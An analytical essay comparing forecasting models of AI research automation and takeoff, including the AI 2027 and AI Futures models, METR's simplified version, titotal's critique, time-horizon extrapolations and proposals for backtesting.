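Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 inspired much of the later work. It tracks effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson estimated how much effective compute AI would need to do 20% of research tasks and how much more to do all of them. Takeoff is the time between reaching the first level and reaching the second, and progress speeds up as AI takes over more tasks.

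According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, correcting some badly estimated inputs moves the model's median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. Errors in the inputs alone can therefore make a takeoff forecast wrong by ten years.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI research becoming fully automated during 2027, which the forecasters considered the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. The accompanying timelines model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers do, much faster and more cheaply. Its central settings start from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than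 the one before. They then added a speed-up from AI's help with research.

The AI Futures Model replaced it in December 2025. It first forecasts an automated coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then models research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until AI matches the best human researcher. The main inputs are computing power, staff, the current doubling time and the time horizon needed to automate coding.

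METR's simplified version, from February 2026, cuts the 33 parameters to eight. Let S be software efficiency, H human labour, C computing power and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. Then

growth rate of S = (H/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining one. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and computing power, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The share of tasks automated, f, follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, C × S. METR deliberately left out superexponential horizons and full automation.

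The simplified model still reaches 99% automation in 2032. Its author assumes that raising automation from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. At the starting rates, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. So even without an accelerating curve, the link between effective compute and automation is a large source of uncertainty.

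| Model | Curve | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Growth equation with feedback from automation | Transformative AI | About 2040, or 2030 with corrected inputs |
| *AI 2027* timelines model, April 2025 | Exponential or superexponential horizon, plus research speed-up | Superhuman coder | August 2027, or November 2029 after corrections |
| METR, February 2026 | Logistic automation, no superexponential horizon | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 |
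| AI Futures Model, April 2026 | Usually superexponential horizon, plus feedback | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Model, November 2026 | Same model, restricted to runs that match recent acceleration | AI matching the best human researchers | February 2027 |

The dates for the *AI 2027* model use Eli Lifland's settings for the time-horizon method. The April 2026 dates are the personal forecasts of Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who adjust the model's output for things it leaves out.

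### One parameter, twenty years

The AI Futures Model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes. Suppose the current doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

T × (1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

months. Growth is exponential if d is 1, superexponential if d is below 1 and slower than exponential if d is above 1. The table starts from an 80% horizon of two hours and a doubling time of four months, and counts 2,000 working hours in a year.

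| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 26 | 30 |
| 5% faster | 32 | 40 |
| Same | 40 | 53 |
| 10% slower | 63 | 102 |

Requiring a ten-year horizon for automated coding instead of a one-year horizon delays its arrival by more than three years on the slowest curve, but barely at all on the fastest. In the actual model, the parameter applies to effective compute rather than calendar time, so each doubling takes even longer if hiring or growth in computing power slows.

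METR found that this parameter alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A user of the December 2025 version who set it to a plain exponential got 2042, about ten years later than Lifland's forecast at the time. The delay must come mainly from the slower growth in computing power and staff that the model projects for later years. If horizons kept doubling every 5.5 months, the forecasters' estimate at that point, they would double about 35 times by 2042, far more than any of the forecasters thought necessary.

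In August, the AI Futures Project gave time horizons less weight for this reason. It added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an automated coder, with uplift minus one doubling every five months. Uplift minus one would then take 21 months to rise from 1 to 19, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

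A method based on company revenue gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo found the agreement encouraging. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three independent groups had made the forecasts.

### titotal's critique

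The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model in June 2025. Its most serious objection was to the model's superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting value.

This makes the forecast insensitive to what AI can do now. It reaches a working-month horizon of 167 hours in 28 months if the starting horizon is 15 minutes, and in 45 months if it is 15 nanoseconds. Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the result by less than a year and a half. On an exponential with the same initial doubling time, the delay would be more than 13 years.

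titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research had already sped up a great deal since 2022, by far more than one of its own forecasters believed. Another part of the published method fitted an S-curve to scores on a research benchmark, with a ceiling that the forecasters had guessed. The simulation used their own estimates of when AI would reach the target score instead of the date from the fitted curve.

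The forecasters fixed a bug that explained much of the poor backcast, and the fix moved the median by nine months. That fix and other corrections, some prompted by a second critic, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters consider such revisions normal in a young field and think an imperfect model is better than unaided intuition.

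They stood by the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more than 45% weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition. If a finite amount of effective compute can produce such an AI, horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. They also argue that long tasks depend on many of the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a one-year task may need to learn little more to do a two-year task.

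The argument from infinite horizons is sound if one accepts its definition, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends. Horizons could grow exponentially until shortly before AI overtakes people. The argument about shared skills is testable, and the evidence so far doesn't support it. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 minutes. But that result only covers tasks of up to about 30 hours, and the forecasters' argument mainly concerns much longer ones.

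titotal and the forecasters agree on one important point: many curves fit the past data and lead to very different futures. titotal drew six, with superhuman coders arriving within a year, in about ten years or never.

### How the curves have done since

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 model. The graph they first shared mistakenly showed a steeper curve than the model produced, and the time horizon had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

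The model's growth rates can also be compared with METR's better-known 50% horizons, assuming both measures grow equally fast. All the forecasts below start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 and leave out the extra research speed-up in the *AI 2027* model.

| Curve | February 2026 | November 2026 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 3.1 hours | 8 hours | 26 hours |
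| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 5.8 hours | 25 hours | 159 hours |
| Superexponential, 4.5 months and 10% faster each time | 6.8 hours | 61 hours | 5,700 hours |
| Measured | 12 hours (5.3–66) | about 40 hours | |

The seven-month curve has clearly fallen behind. In November, the other exponential was too low by a factor of 1.6 and the superexponential was too high by a factor of 1.5. These errors are too similar to favor either curve, given that the 40-hour figure is second-hand and METR had changed its tasks. A year from now, the two curves will differ by a factor of 36, so they will be much easier to tell apart if METR can still measure horizons that long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged January task set as nearly saturated.

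Outside METR's tasks, *AI 2027* has a mixed record. It predicted a score of 85% on a popular coding benchmark by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the estimate was 70–90%. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the takeoff slows by the same factor as the years before it, but a slow approach doesn't necessarily mean a slow takeoff.

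Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% horizons are more than a hundred times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for their own research work. Even if some of the research tasks were impossible, the gap is a reason not to take the scenario's hours literally.

### Why the forecasts jumped to 2027

AI's contribution to research was one of the scenario's worst predictions in February. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought it was five months ahead of the scenario. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, and they attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration from AI by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive of the group.

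They then kept only the simulation runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure. In those runs, the median date for an AI matching the best human researchers is February 2027. Runs that also show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May give later dates, because they usually speed up less steeply.

This filter treats a rough estimate as exact. METR thought an overall speed-up of only 1.3 was plausible. If AI caused 80% of that gain, its contribution would be about 1.24-fold, little more than the figure used for May. Relying on the surviving runs is also a problem, because a model that gave so little probability to an outcome may have the wrong structure, and the runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

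Their simpler extrapolations don't depend on the filter. Extending the recent growth in research taste gives mid to late 2027, extending Anthropic's published automation levels gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. None includes further acceleration from automation. They rely heavily on recent data from one company, so they share the risk that its past year was unusual.

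Even if takeoff models are right about AI research, takeoff might take longer than they forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings are about automating AI research and provide no evidence about the step from there to outperforming experts in every field. That step might require data from fields where feedback is slow or hard to collect. The AI Futures Model's forecasts of general superintelligence assume that the step is just another stage of AI research, which is one of the main points in dispute.

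### Is past technology a fair comparison?

The usual argument for using the historical record starts from the finding that simple formulas tend to forecast better. Nordhaus's law, which had an extra constant, fitted past costs well but forecast them badly. This can happen far more easily with a model that has 33 parameters and a few years of data. Its defenders can reply that most of the parameters are informed guesses, not fitted to the data, and that a simple trend leaves out automation. The AI Futures Model assigned a probability of under 4% to an acceleration that a steady exponential would have ruled out.

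Many trends have also outlasted predictions of their end, including those in solar power and hard disk density. But nobody has counted how often such predictions fail, and chip makers made the opposite mistake by expecting clock speeds to keep rising. Recent AI forecasts have more often been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress. Todd's own extrapolations of the trend were also too low. This favours extending a recent trend over predicting an imminent plateau, but 18 months is too short to show that the bias will last.

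Critics of the comparison point out that no past technology did the research that improved it, so the historical record can't show what happens when research is fully automated. The best reply is that the record does include feedback loops, and these depended on more than one step working well. Population growth, for example, slowed once prosperity stopped leading to larger families. An AI feedback loop could likewise slow if it lacked chips or useful experiments.

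The inputs behind the AI trend are changing too, and ryan_greenblatt estimates that horizons were already doubling faster in 2024, every 185 days. A single line fitted to the whole period averages over different levels of spending, training methods and, lately, help from AI. But changing inputs can slow a trend as easily as speed it up. METR expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 on any reasonable model unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. In its example of a wall, computing power and staff grow more slowly around 2030 and companies find nothing new to scale up, much as happened with disks.

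The historical record is therefore most useful for forecasting the next year or two, while people still do much of the research, and for judging how wide a forecast's range should be. After those years, it makes more sense to plot progress against research effort than against time, although the exponent of that curve is poorly known.

### A two-year forecast with three cases

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months. If that trend holds for two years, horizons will grow 64-fold. If it stalls after six months, they will grow about 3-fold over the same two years. If the doubling time instead halves to two months at the start, they will grow about 4,000-fold.

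Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error for each case. From 2019 to November 2026, time horizons grew about 4.2-fold a year. If that growth is as volatile as its speed suggests, the typical error after two years is a factor of nine. In the stall case, the error is a factor of 2.7, assuming that nearly all the volatility comes from the six months of fast growth.

| Case | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years | Growth within one typical error |
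|---|---|---|---|
| Stall after six months | 2.8-fold | 113 hours | 1 to 8 |
| Trend holds | 64-fold | 2,560 hours | 7 to 570 |
| Slope doubles | 4,096-fold | 164,000 hours | 460 to 37,000 |

The central results for a stall and a doubled slope are both within the 95% range of the trend case. But the volatility of time horizons is a guess, because no product in the cost data improved nearly as fast. If it were half as large, the typical error would be a factor of three, and both results would be outside the range.

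The doubled-slope case should not count acceleration that is already in the trend. Suppose AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast and the observed doubling time is four months. Without AI's help, the doubling time would be 6.8 months. A forecaster who applies the 1.7 again to the four months gets 2.4 months, and the two-year forecast rises from 64-fold to almost 1,200-fold. The AI Futures Project corrected a related mistake in August. It had modeled today's pace as what people would achieve alone, so it forecast progress that was too fast. Doubling the slope from here would require AI's speedup to rise from 1.7-fold to 3.4-fold.

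The weights on the three cases matter more than any other choice. History gives a rough guide to them over a two-year period. The stalls in processors, disks and memory imply about a 5% chance of a stall, and computing's two sharp speed-ups between 1850 and 2006 imply about a 3% chance of a speed-up. The Lindy rule gives a 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend changes in either direction. The table splits this 22% equally between a stall and a speed-up, and adds two sets of weights for people with strong views. The table's milestone is a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours.

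| Weights on stall, trend and doubled slope | Average growth | Milestone within one year | Within two years | Within two years, with historical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 92%, 3% (past rates) | 182-fold | 3% | 95% | 53% |
| 11%, 78%, 11% (Lindy rule) | 501-fold | 11% | 89% | 53% |
| 50%, 45%, 5% (limits are close) | 235-fold | 5% | 50% | 30% |
| 10%, 40%, 50% (strong feedback) | 2,074-fold | 50% | 90% | 69% |

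Average growth is a poor summary because the fastest case dominates it. A forecaster who gives a stall a 50% chance gets a higher average than one who uses past rates, only because the first gives the doubled slope two more percentage points of probability. The chance of reaching a milestone is more informative, but the date determines which cases' weights matter. Without the error ranges, only the doubled slope reaches the working-year milestone within one year, while every case except a stall reaches it within two.

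Including historical error sharply reduces most of the two-year chances because the trend case passes the milestone with only about six weeks to spare. The last column probably overstates the uncertainty a little. Farmer and Lafond's errors already include some stalls and accelerations, so combining them with separate cases for these counts part of the risk twice.

### How to backtest a takeoff model

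METR doubts that anyone can backtest a whole model of this kind on years when AI did hardly any research. Forecasters can still test its parts. For the time-horizon part, they could cut off the data at several past dates, fit each curve to the earlier data, and compare its forecasts with later measurements.

A crude test uses three of METR's revised horizons: two seconds for GPT-2, 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An accelerating curve passes through all three if the first doubling takes 8.3 months and each later one takes 4.4% less time. Extended to November 2026, this curve gives 22 hours, while an exponential through the first and last points gives 9 hours. The measured figure was about 40 hours. The accelerating curve is closer, but three points determine it exactly, which leaves no data to check the fit. METR's January 2026 revision also lowered the horizons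 of early models, which makes the acceleration look stronger than it would have to a forecaster in early 2025.

Testing the feedback part of the model, in which AI contributes to research, requires data from 2025 onwards. The AI Futures Project could keep every released version of its model unchanged and score its predictions for coding uplift, revenue and the overall pace of progress as results come in. It could run each version twice, with and without the feedback. If the run with feedback doesn't predict the following year better, the extra parameters for feedback are not yet improving the forecast.

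Researchers could use older fields, such as computer chess or vision, to test the equation for how quickly ideas get harder to find. They could estimate the returns to research effort from the first half of a field's record, then use the actual growth in effort to predict progress in the second half. An accurate prediction would support the equation for human research, but not the assumption that AI labour can replace human research.

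All these tests should include a plain exponential, refitted at each starting date, as a baseline that a takeoff model should have to beat. A forecaster who had updated the doubling time as new models appeared would have done far better than one who kept it at seven months.
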